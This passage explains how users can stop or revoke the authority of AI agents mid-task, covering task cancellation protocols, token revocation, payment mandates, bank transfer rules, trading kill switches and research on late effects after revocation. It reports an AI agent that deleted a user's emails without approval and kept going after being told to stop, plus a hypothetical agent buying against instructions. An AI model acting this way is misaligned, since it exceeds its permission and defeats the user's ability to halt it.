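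After cancelling a task, the client has to keep checking until the task reaches a final status to find out what happened. The extension does not require this, and lets the client delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. The server may also discard the task once its stated lifetime ends, which is an hour in one example. An agent that spends money should save the task ID and keep checking. The status "cancelled" means only that the request ended before completion. A tool that pays a deposit and then books a room could therefore report "cancelled" after paying the deposit.

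These rules are likely to spread. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the extension has final status, and it describes moving tasks into the core protocol once enough developers have adopted them.

### Telling another agent to stop

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents work together "without needing access to each other's internal state", even if different companies built them. This protects each company's software, but also means one agent cannot look inside another to check whether it has stopped.

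According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, an agent works on a task until it needs input or authorisation, or until the task reaches a final state (completed, cancelled, rejected or failed). Under the A2A specification, an agent that receives a cancellation request tries to stop the task but may not succeed. A successful reply contains the task and its current state, whereas MCP's extension returns an empty acknowledgement.

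Google Cloud's *Method* states that in Google's implementation "one should expect no more task updates" after a cancellation, if the agent supports cancelling. Work may continue after the updates stop, so a user who has just cancelled a purchase needs one more update to know whether it went through. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, the documentation for its tool for sending cancellation requests, warns that the agent may already have finished, in which case the tool returns the final state unchanged.

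Suppose the AI agent sends the second agent a cancellation request at 10:12, eight minutes before the $800 programme order is due. If the second agent complies, it never places the order. If it ignores the request and places the order, the company that runs it can hardly claim that it had no notice. The request would therefore also have a legal effect, because it would end the second agent's actual authority, which might otherwise have continued.

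If the cancellation request arrives at 10:25, the reply will probably be "completed", and the printer's order stands. The request covers only the task between the two agents. A third agent engaged by the second is notified of the cancellation only if the second sends it a separate request.

### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, posted that an AI agent had continued deleting her emails after she told it to stop. TechCrunch and other outlets reported her account. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her computer, to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it started deleting them without waiting. It kept deleting emails after she sent messages from her phone, until she reached the computer and stopped the program.

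Yue said her inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so lost her instruction to wait. The evidence is mainly her account and the screenshots she posted, but the incident illustrates that sending an agent a message is different from ending the process that runs it. No provider was running the software for her, so nobody else could have received the message and intervened. If the agent had been placing orders, the sellers would have seen nothing unusual.

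### Revoking access to an account

A user can cut off an agent's access to their accounts instead of asking it to stop. Many websites use OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's account without knowing the password. The application presents an access token, a piece of data that the website accepts as proof of permission.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, with a token the user may have approved weeks earlier. The shop sees a valid token, but only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Similarly, if the user sends a revocation only to the provider, the token still works until it expires or someone revokes it.

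Under RFC 7009, an internet standard from 2013, an application revokes a token by sending it to the server that issued it, which then invalidates it. The standard warns that the revocation may take time to reach every server. Some tokens contain all the information a website needs to check them, so the website may accept one until it expires without contacting the issuer. If the venue's system works this way and the agent's token expires at 10:30, revoking it at 10:10 would not block the acceptance at 10:11.

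Revoking a token prevents an agent from making new requests with it, but does not stop a job that a service has already accepted, because the service checked the token when the request came in. If an agent ordered a lamp and the user then revoked its token, the seller would still ship the lamp.

Revoking a token can have a legal advantage over sending the agent a message, because the business that holds the user's account often issues the token itself. If the venue issued the agent's token and processed its revocation at 10:10, the venue would have reason to know that the agent no longer had permission to use the account. The venue would then have a much harder time relying on apparent authority at 10:11. This argument is weaker against a seller on a marketplace, because the marketplace, not the seller, would have processed the revocation.

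A bill in the US Senate would build on this idea. According to Luitel, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, covers agents whose authority is limited and revocable, and generally requires them to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require records that link the user's instructions to the shop's and the payment service's. Without such a link, a user who can prove that they revoked the agent's authority at 10:10 could still struggle to prove which orders came later.

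### A card payment and its mandate

When the AI agent orders the lamps, the card issuer authorises the payment, which reserves $2,000 of the user's credit or balance. The seller later captures the payment, often when it ships the goods, and the money then moves to the seller. If the seller cancels the order before capture, it can release the reservation. After capture, it has to refund the money. Blocking the card stops new purchases but generally does not stop a seller from capturing a payment the issuer has already authorised.

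Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a signed record, called a mandate, to show what the user has allowed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes two forms. An open mandate lets the agent buy while the user is away, within limits such as the permitted items, sellers and maximum price. A closed mandate covers one particular purchase. Before completing a sale, the seller must check that the signature is valid, that the mandate matches the purchase and that the purchase falls within the limits. The user's digital wallet makes similar checks before it releases a payment token.

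AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* contains no procedure for revoking a mandate the user has signed. It recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and that shopping agents give users a way to manage active mandates. The table shows what withdrawing a mandate can achieve if the AI agent buys the lamps under AP2.

| Stage of the lamp purchase | Effect of withdrawing the mandate | How the user gets the $2,000 back |
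|---|---|---|
| User has signed an open mandate, but the agent has bought nothing | Prevents the purchase only if the agent stops using the mandate | No money has moved |
| Agent has signed for the lamps, and the wallet has issued a payment token | None by itself, though the wallet, card network or payment processor may invalidate the token | No money has moved |
| Card issuer has authorised the payment | None | Seller releases the reservation |
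| Seller has captured the payment | None | Seller gives a refund, or the user disputes the charge |

AP2 mentions invalidating payment tokens as a defence against an agent that tries to use one mandate for several purchases. A wallet could presumably do the same when a user revokes an agent's authority, but the protocol does not require it to.

At the first stage, the user depends on the agent's own software to stop using the mandate. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of AP2's design, which treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. In the documentation's example, an open mandate lasts one hour. If the user signs one at 10:00 and revokes the agent's authority at 10:10, sellers could keep accepting it for another 50 minutes. The credential format AP2 uses has an optional field for specifying where sellers can check whether a credential is still valid. Making that check compulsory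 in AP2 would close much of this gap.

A mandate could also strengthen a seller's legal case. An open mandate signed by the user and listing the venue would give the venue the evidence of apparent authority it otherwise lacks. The venue could probably rely on that mandate at 10:11 unless it had some other reason to know of the revocation.

AP2's dispute rules treat mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and each company saw, but include no record of a revocation. A user could therefore face signed proof that the agent had authority at 10:00 and have no equivalent proof that they withdrew it at 10:10. They should keep a copy of the revocation with the time it was sent.

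The protocol does not yet cover an agent that passes a mandate to another agent, so it does not specify how the second agent could pay the printer or how the user could stop it.

### Shopping agents' terms

Some shopping agents avoid most of these problems by asking the user to approve every payment, so a user who has changed their mind can refuse. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced such a service on 13 November, initially for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan.

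This protection covers payments, but an agent can create obligations without paying anything. The AI agent's offer to the caterer at 10:05 led to a $5,000 contract without needing a card. A provider that wants users to approve each commitment would have to ask them before its agent sends an offer or accepts a quote, as well as before it pays.

For orders placed before the user stops the agent, the terms mostly refer the user to the seller. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, reports that OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card dispute protections. Google's description of its agentic checkout feature in the AP2 documentation implies a similar division, because the agent buys directly on the store's website at the user's direction. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service*, which are not specific to AI agents,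 make shoppers responsible for their purchases and sellers responsible for returns and most refunds.

Stopping the agent does not cancel an order under any of these provisions. A user who approves a $2,000 lamp purchase at 10:01 and dismisses the agent at 10:10 has to ask the seller to cancel the order. Disputing the charge would be a poor substitute if the seller delivers the right lamps on time, because the user approved the payment and received what they ordered.

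Users may not keep approving every purchase. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and Wagman, who founded an AI company, argues that an agent needing approval for each purchase is merely a faster checkout button. Wagman wants mandates to include conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". That condition would especially help a user who might revoke an agent's authority partway through a task, because more of the agent's purchases could be reversed.

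### Recalling a bank transfer

Bank transfers have a cut-off for cancellation too. In the United States, section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers cancelling the kind of transfer that businesses usually make by wire. Suppose a firm arranging the launch event instructs its bank to send the caterer $5,000. The firm can cancel if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the instruction. The firm's own bank generally accepts by sending the transfer on. After that, the firm normally needs the bank's agreement to cancel, and the bank must also cancel its own instruction to the next bank.

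Once the caterer's bank has accepted the transfer, it can be cancelled only if the banks agree and the payment was unauthorised or resulted from one of a few mistakes, such as paying twice, paying the wrong person or paying too much. Calling off an event does not count as such a mistake. A payment that the AI agent ordered after losing its authority might count as unauthorised, but a bank that followed an agreed security procedure may still be able to treat the order as the firm's own.

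Under Article 80 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer generally cannot revoke a payment order once their bank has received it. If a separate service starts the payment, the customer cannot revoke the order after consenting to that service starting it. If the payment is scheduled for a later date, the customer can revoke the order until the end of the business day before that date. After these deadlines, revoking the order requires the bank's agreement and, for some payments, the recipient's.

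The directive treats permission for a series of payments much as agency law treats an agent's authority. Under Article 64, a customer can withdraw consent to the series, which makes any later payments unauthorised but does not affect payments that have already become irrevocable.

Recalling a payment does not cancel the debt. If the firm stops the $5,000 transfer in time, it still owes the caterer $5,000, and failing to pay is a breach. Similarly, a final payment does not bind the user to an unauthorised purchase that they have disowned, such as the projector bundle.

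### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Financial markets have more experience with stopping software that makes contracts. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality". A firm must be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders" on every trading venue it is connected to.

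The function does not undo completed trades. Suppose an algorithm has placed 100 orders to buy shares, and 30 have gone through when the firm uses the function. The function cancels the other 70, but the firm must still pay for the shares it bought in the first 30. If it no longer wants them, it must sell them at the current market price. Contract law makes nearly the same distinction between an unaccepted offer and a contract.

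Cancelling everything at once is easier for a trader on an exchange than for an AI agent arranging an event. The exchange has a standard message for cancelling orders and precise rules on when an order becomes a trade. The agent may have made offers by email, chat and web form, and someone must withdraw each one separately, if the law still allows it.

Article 12 also requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order. AI providers could adopt this requirement more easily. A provider could add open offers and holds to its list of engaged agents, then contact every party on the list as soon as the user presses stop.

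In the launch example, such a system would have blocked the venue booking at 10:11, withdrawn the offer to the caterer and told the second agent not to order programmes. If it had done all this within a minute of the revocation, and American law governed the offer to the caterer, the user would have owed $2,000 for the lamps instead of up to $10,800.

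## Tests of whether revoked work can still take effect

A provider that reacts to a revocation within a minute may still not know whether a request its software sent earlier is on its way to a seller. Three computer security studies from August and September 2026 examine what can happen to such requests. They deal with revoking digital permissions, so they cover what a system can still do but not what the user owes.

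### The effect frontier

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, traces a permission from when someone grants it to its final effect. A system checks the permission and authorises a particular request, which may then pass through queues, retries and other programs before it takes effect. The effect frontier is the last point where the effect can still be prevented.

In the launch example, the frontier for the venue booking is probably 10:11, when the venue's system records the acceptance. Until then, the system could have rejected the booking. Someone can still cancel it afterwards, but Santos-Grueiro treats a cancellation as a new event that does not erase the acceptance.

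On this account, authority has ended only when no new authority can be issued and nothing already authorised can still have an effect that the user rejects. Suppose the venue's website refuses every request from the AI agent after 10:10, which meets the first condition. If the website approved a booking request at 10:09 and left it in a queue, the booking can still go through at 10:11, so the second condition is not met.

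The second condition allows some work to continue. For example, an agent that has lost its authority to buy could keep saving receipts for the user, as long as nothing it is still doing can result in a purchase.

Whether a queued request can still take effect after revocation depends on when the receiving service checks authority. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, distinguish services that check when they accept a request from those that check when they carry it out. If a service checks only when it accepts a request, an accepted request can still go ahead after, for example, an access token is revoked. Checking when the request is carried out suits users better, but the user's own software cannot provide that check.

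### A permission deleted on every server

Santos-Grueiro's most detailed test used Apache Kafka, an open-source system that stores streams of records and passes them between programs. Kafka runs on several servers, and each checks for itself whether a program may write records. When an administrator deletes a permission, some servers may apply the change later than others.

Kafka can report that the deletion is complete before every server has applied it. In all ten trials that relied on this report, a server that had not yet applied the deletion accepted a request and wrote the record.

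Waiting until every server has applied the deletion does not always stop a request whose permission was revoked, although Santos-Grueiro's first model treated the revocation as complete at that point. To test the model, Santos-Grueiro paused a request just after a server had checked its permission, deleted the permission, waited for every server to apply the deletion, and then released the request. The server still wrote the record. Kafka was working correctly, because it checks permission before writing and this request had already passed the check.

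The repair, called Effect Fence, tracks requests between the check and the write. Each request that passes the check gets a lease, a temporary marker that it is under way. When someone revokes the permission, the servers stop issuing leases under it, and the system reports the revocation complete only after the existing leases end. In ten trials, no record appeared after that report, and all ten writes that should have succeeded did.

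Effect Fence waits for the earlier request to finish rather than stopping it, so the unwanted record may still appear, but only before the confirmation. A venue with a similar system could truthfully tell the user at 10:12 that the AI agent can make no more bookings, even though the 10:11 booking would still be there.

Both parts of the repair are necessary. Santos-Grueiro tested three partial versions in eight runs each, including one that blocked new requests without waiting for old ones, and the old request could still get through in every run. A cruder version, which paused all writes on the server until the old request had finished, worked but also delayed unrelated requests.

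With 32 programs writing at once, the full repair typically reduced the number of records handled per second by about 19 per cent, though the results varied widely between runs. That slowdown is serious for a system that handles thousands of records a second, but probably minor for software that places a few orders an hour. The extra wait was also short. Once the servers' reports were up to date, the median time between Kafka's own report and Effect Fence's confirmation was 18.6 milliseconds, though a stalled request would make it longer.

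### Empty queues and approved requests

NATS, another open-source messaging system, lets an administrator purge stored messages. In Santos-Grueiro's test, a program received a message before the purge. Afterwards, NATS showed no messages stored, waiting for delivery or waiting for acknowledgement. But the program still had its copy, and in all 30 trials it then published a new record elsewhere.

A provider's status page could mislead a user in the same way. It might show no pending tasks at 10:11 because a worker has already taken the task of accepting the venue's quote out of the queue. In the NATS test, when success was reported only after the program finished, no later record appeared in any of the 30 trials.

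The NATS maintainers told Santos-Grueiro that they intended purging to work this way. Purging clears the store, but it is a mistake to infer that work on its contents has stopped.

Another test used Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many computers. Santos-Grueiro paused a request after Kubernetes had approved it, then deleted the permission. Kubernetes rejected a new request of the same kind but carried out the paused one when it resumed, in all 30 trials. Checking the permission again just before the final step blocked the paused request every time and let through all 30 requests that still had permission. The permission could still change in the small gap between the second check and storage.

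For purchases, a second check is more useful than waiting, because it can stop the earlier request. It is like checking for revocation before each payment, except that the system receiving the request does the checking. The venue's system would check at 10:11 whether the AI agent still had permission, even if it had approved the request a minute earlier.

An AI agent may not be able to use such a check even when a service offers one. Santos-Grueiro examined 20 operations to see whether a relevant control remained after developers wrapped the service in a code library and then in a tool. The libraries kept the control in all 20. The tools kept it in 11, omitted it in two, weakened it in two and moved it to a different point in the process in five.

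The software platform GitHub has an option that lets a program merge a code change only if the code is still the version someone reviewed. GitHub's official tool for AI agents omitted this option, and in one complete run it merged a different version. A room-booking tool could likewise omit an option such as "book only if this customer's permission is still valid".

Santos-Grueiro's results show that these paths exist but don't measure how often requests take them. The tests paused each request at the point where a revocation would miss it, so ten failures out of ten do not mean that Kafka usually fails. One person wrote both the models and the tests, and the Kafka result covers one kind of write on a fixed group of servers. A computer checked the proofs, but only against the models as written, so it could not have detected a path that a model left out, which was the flaw in the first Kafka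 model.

Khan found in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) that, in widely used frameworks for building AI agents, work already handed off could take effect after the caller saw a cancellation.

### A queued message and a reservation

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which a task can still produce an effect after it is marked as cancelled, the agent's access token has stopped working, and the agent's program has closed. A user might look for these three signs to check that stopping the agent worked.

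In their case, the agent has obtained a reservation from a provider and a queue has accepted its message. A separate worker program can pick up the message later and turn the reservation into a final commitment. In the launch example, the AI agent could have left a scheduling service the instruction "confirm the held room at 10:30", and closing the agent's program at 10:12 would not remove it.

Each sign is accurate, but none covers the queued message. Although the case is hypothetical, each step is ordinary behaviour for software that handles long tasks.

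Shutting down everything the agent has touched would not be a good solution either, because the worker may be doing jobs for someone else, or for the same user under a separate instruction. Zhu and Wang therefore aim to end one source of authority while leaving the others in place.

### The cut and the fences

Zhu and Wang's procedure starts with a cut, a permanent entry in a central record that retires the current version of the user's authorisation. After the cut, nobody can issue or extend authority under that version. But a program that already has such authority can still use it, because the companies it deals with may not have heard about the cut.

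Each receiving system, such as the venue's booking software, must therefore install a fence at the point where it makes commitments. From then on, it refuses any request that relies on the retired version. Requests it accepted before installing the fence still stand, but it must issue a receipt for each.

If the cut was at 10:10 and the venue installed its fence at 10:12, the 10:11 booking would fall between them. The venue would issue a receipt for the booking, and the final certificate would account for it without cancelling it. Zhu and Wang tested this situation with one request that the receiving system accepted before the cut and another that it accepted between the cut and the fence. The procedure issued its certificate only after both requests had receipts.

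The venue's own records show whether the booking or the fence came first, so nobody has to compare the venue's clock with the provider's. That helps when $3,000 may depend on a single minute.

In agency law, the rough counterpart of the cut is telling the agent that its authority has ended, and the rough counterpart of the fence is telling the venue. The second comparison is less exact because a fence refuses requests automatically, while a venue manager who reads the user's email still has to act on it.

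Messages between companies need separate treatment. While a message is in transit, the sending system can correctly report that it has nothing left to send, and the receiving system can correctly report that it has received nothing, but the message can still cause a purchase. Zhu and Wang's procedure gives each message a unique identifier and requires a record of what happened to it.

The procedure then gives one of three verdicts.

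| Verdict | What the evidence shows | In the launch example |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed system has a fence, and there is a record of what happened to all earlier work | Every seller's system now refuses the AI agent, and the venue has issued a receipt for the 10:11 booking |
| Not quiescent | Something can still act under the old authority | The second agent can still order the programmes |
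| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing or contradictory | The printer's system has not answered |

Waiting alone does not change a verdict. If the printer's system has still not responded after an hour, the verdict remains "indeterminate", whereas ordinary software might time out and show the task as stopped. A provider that adopted this rule would have to tell some users that it did not know whether their task had ended.

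### Seventeen cases on one system

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the procedure and ran it on 17 cases. Seven involved an effect that a worker program had scheduled under the old authority. To compare cancellation, a cut and a fence, they had the worker report that the effect was ready, acknowledge a cancellation request, and then try to carry out the effect anyway.

| What the researchers did | Runs | Late effect |
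|---|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation request only | 2 | Accepted |
| Made a cut but installed no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Made a cut and installed a fence | 2 | Rejected |
| Did both, then restarted the system | 1 | Rejected |
| Did both while another process had data from before the cut | 1 | Rejected |

The first three rows had the same timing and scheduled effect, so the fence explains the difference. The last two rows cover common ways a safeguard can fail. A system that kept its fences only in temporary memory would lose them in a restart, and a process with old data might have no record of the cut.

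The other ten cases included missing fences, messages still in transit and attempts to use only part of a required authorisation. All 17 ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to look valid.

The tests are good evidence that the software follows its design. They contacted no outside service and moved no money, and their "effects" were harmless entries in a local record, so they provide no evidence about any seller. The broader claim that the procedure works across many companies rests on a mathematical proof, which assumes, among other things, that the list of systems is complete and that each system enforces its fence.

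That assumption would often fail for an event. The lamp seller may run an online shop that could add a fence, but a caterer who takes orders by email could not. Zhu and Wang show that if a system reveals too little about its pending work and cannot block it, an outside observer can't always tell whether an order is still pending. Two such systems could give identical answers while only one still had an order to carry out, so better software on the user's side would not remove this limit.

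### Which agents should lose authority

Fences also require someone to decide which agents have lost their authority, which is harder when several agents share a helper. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) uses a delegation graph, in which each point is an agent and each arrow shows that one agent has delegated authority to another. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of arrows leads to it from a trusted source, here the user.

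Let G be the graph and reach(G) the set of agents that such chains reach. If someone revokes a link e, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

The backslash means "without", so the formula gives the agents that had authority before the revocation but no longer have it once e is gone.

Suppose the user has agent A arranging the launch and agent B handling publicity. Both delegate to the same printing agent, C. Excluding the user, reach(G) is {A, B, C}.

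| Links revoked | Agents still reached | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | A, B, C | None |
| B → C | A, B, C | None |
| A → C and B → C | A, B | C |

If A has given C authority both directly and through B, revoking only the direct link leaves C's authority intact. Revoking the link through B as well removes that authority. Software that calculated the effect of each revocation separately and added the results would wrongly leave C with its authority, because neither revocation has an effect on its own.

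Liu and colleagues tested this shortcut on 39,991 sets of links in randomly generated graphs, revoking two to four links at a time. On average, the shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21 per cent of the sets. A user who calls off both the launch and the publicity should therefore have the two revocations processed together.

One of the two ways to get a revocation wrong is over-revocation, which cuts off agents that should keep their authority. If C has engaged a delivery agent, D, a system that responds to the revocation of A → C by cutting off C and everything below it would stop both agents and the publicity work.

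Under-revocation leaves authority with agents that should have lost it. Suppose only A delegates to C, and another company runs D. Revoking A → C should cut off both C and D, but a system that tracks only its own company's agents would cut off only C. For a user who has called off an event, this is the worse error, because D may keep making commitments.

### Replaying 500 workflows

Liu and colleagues looked for shared agents in workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting AI agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 records of which agent had called which. These records contained 2,000 delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. In eight, the sharing crossed from one organisation's agents to another's.

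The researchers then replayed the traces and withdrew links one at a time. In 320 cases, the agent that lost a link still had another source of authority. Their rule kept the agent in all of them, while tree-wide revocation, which cuts off everything below the withdrawn link, removed it every time. In all 880 cases where authority should have ended across an organisational boundary, revocation confined to one organisation left some of it in place.

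The perfect score on the 320 cases is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers selected cases in which the agent had another source, and their rule defines keeping such an agent as correct. Sharing appeared in about half of the cells, which is more informative because it shows that sharing is more than a theoretical complication. However, the researchers designed the workflows themselves, and the 20 runs of each cell mainly show that the recording software is stable. The researchers also analysed the code of 28 applications by other developers and found that 31 of the 47 graphs they extracted had at least one point with more than one incoming link.

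The rule also assumes that any single source of authority is enough. If a firm requires both its events manager and its finance manager to approve printing, the printing agent should stop when either manager withdraws approval, but the rule would let it continue with only one approval.

Jobs that the printing agent, C, has already started raise a further difficulty. C may keep its authority to print brochures for B, but that should not let it finish the programmes it was printing for A. Liu and colleagues record what each delegation permits, but their rule decides only which agents keep a permission and does not cover work in progress.

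In Zhu and Wang's procedure, a job started under one authorisation can continue under another only if the second independently covers the same operation, and the system must record the switch. In the example, the brochures would go ahead and the programmes would stop.

Liu and colleagues leave aside how a revocation reaches each agent, which also affects when a sub-agent's legal authority ends. They suggest estimating how many actions an agent could still take after a revocation by adding the time it relies on a stored permission to the time the revocation takes to arrive, then multiplying the total by the rate at which the agent acts. If a printing agent places two orders a minute, checks its permission every five minutes and receives revocations after one minute, it could place up to 2 × (5 + 1) = 12 orders after the user revokes its authority.

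### From test systems to live commerce

None of these experiments measured how often a user's revocation arrives too late. That depends on how long real requests take to go from approval to effect, and on when people change their minds. A user is less likely to revoke authority while a shop completes an order in a fifth of a second than while an AI agent works through a queue of 20 purchases over an hour. Providers could measure this frequency by comparing the time of each revocation with the time of the last order a seller accepted afterwards.

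Sellers also use staff and older systems to handle requests behind their websites. A venue's booking software might install a fence at 10:12, but an employee might still type an earlier request into a separate calendar at 10:20. A replay that ends at the website would miss that booking. A venue also earns money from accepting bookings, so it may be slow to adopt a system for refusing them. Test systems don't reproduce this incentive.

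In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) conclude that as an organisation's agents begin to deal with other organisations' agents, the available controls move beyond that organisation's reach. Fences are a clear example, since they work only where sellers install them, and the provider cannot make sellers do so.

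A controlled test can also avoid uncertain results, because the researchers can inspect every system afterwards. But suppose the venue's website times out at 10:11. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, revoking the permission blocks another attempt but does not show whether the first one succeeded. Until the venue confirms the outcome, the user should treat the room as possibly booked.

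Checking the website may not be enough either. Zhu and colleagues point out that a service may correctly show no booking while an earlier request is still on its way, or may take time to display a booking it has already made. A user who sees no booking at 10:12 and reserves another venue could end up with two rooms.

An AI agent that retries after a timeout can make this worse. Services often detect duplicates by giving each operation an identifier that stays the same when the software repeats the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that an agent may instead change the details, split the order or switch to another tool. The service may then treat the new attempt as a separate purchase. Santos-Grueiro's tests show that identifiers also have time limits. In one test, NATS stored identifiers for half a second, and a request repeated after 0.8 seconds took effect again.

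Even if every system passes these tests, the results don't settle what the user owes. A late order that gets past every safeguard may not bind the user if the seller cannot show apparent authority. The user can also owe money when every safeguard works, because the caterer can accept the offer without any further action from the AI agent. Every system in the example could have a fence by 10:13, and the user would still owe $5,000 if the caterer accepted at 10:14, unless someone had already withdrawn the offer.
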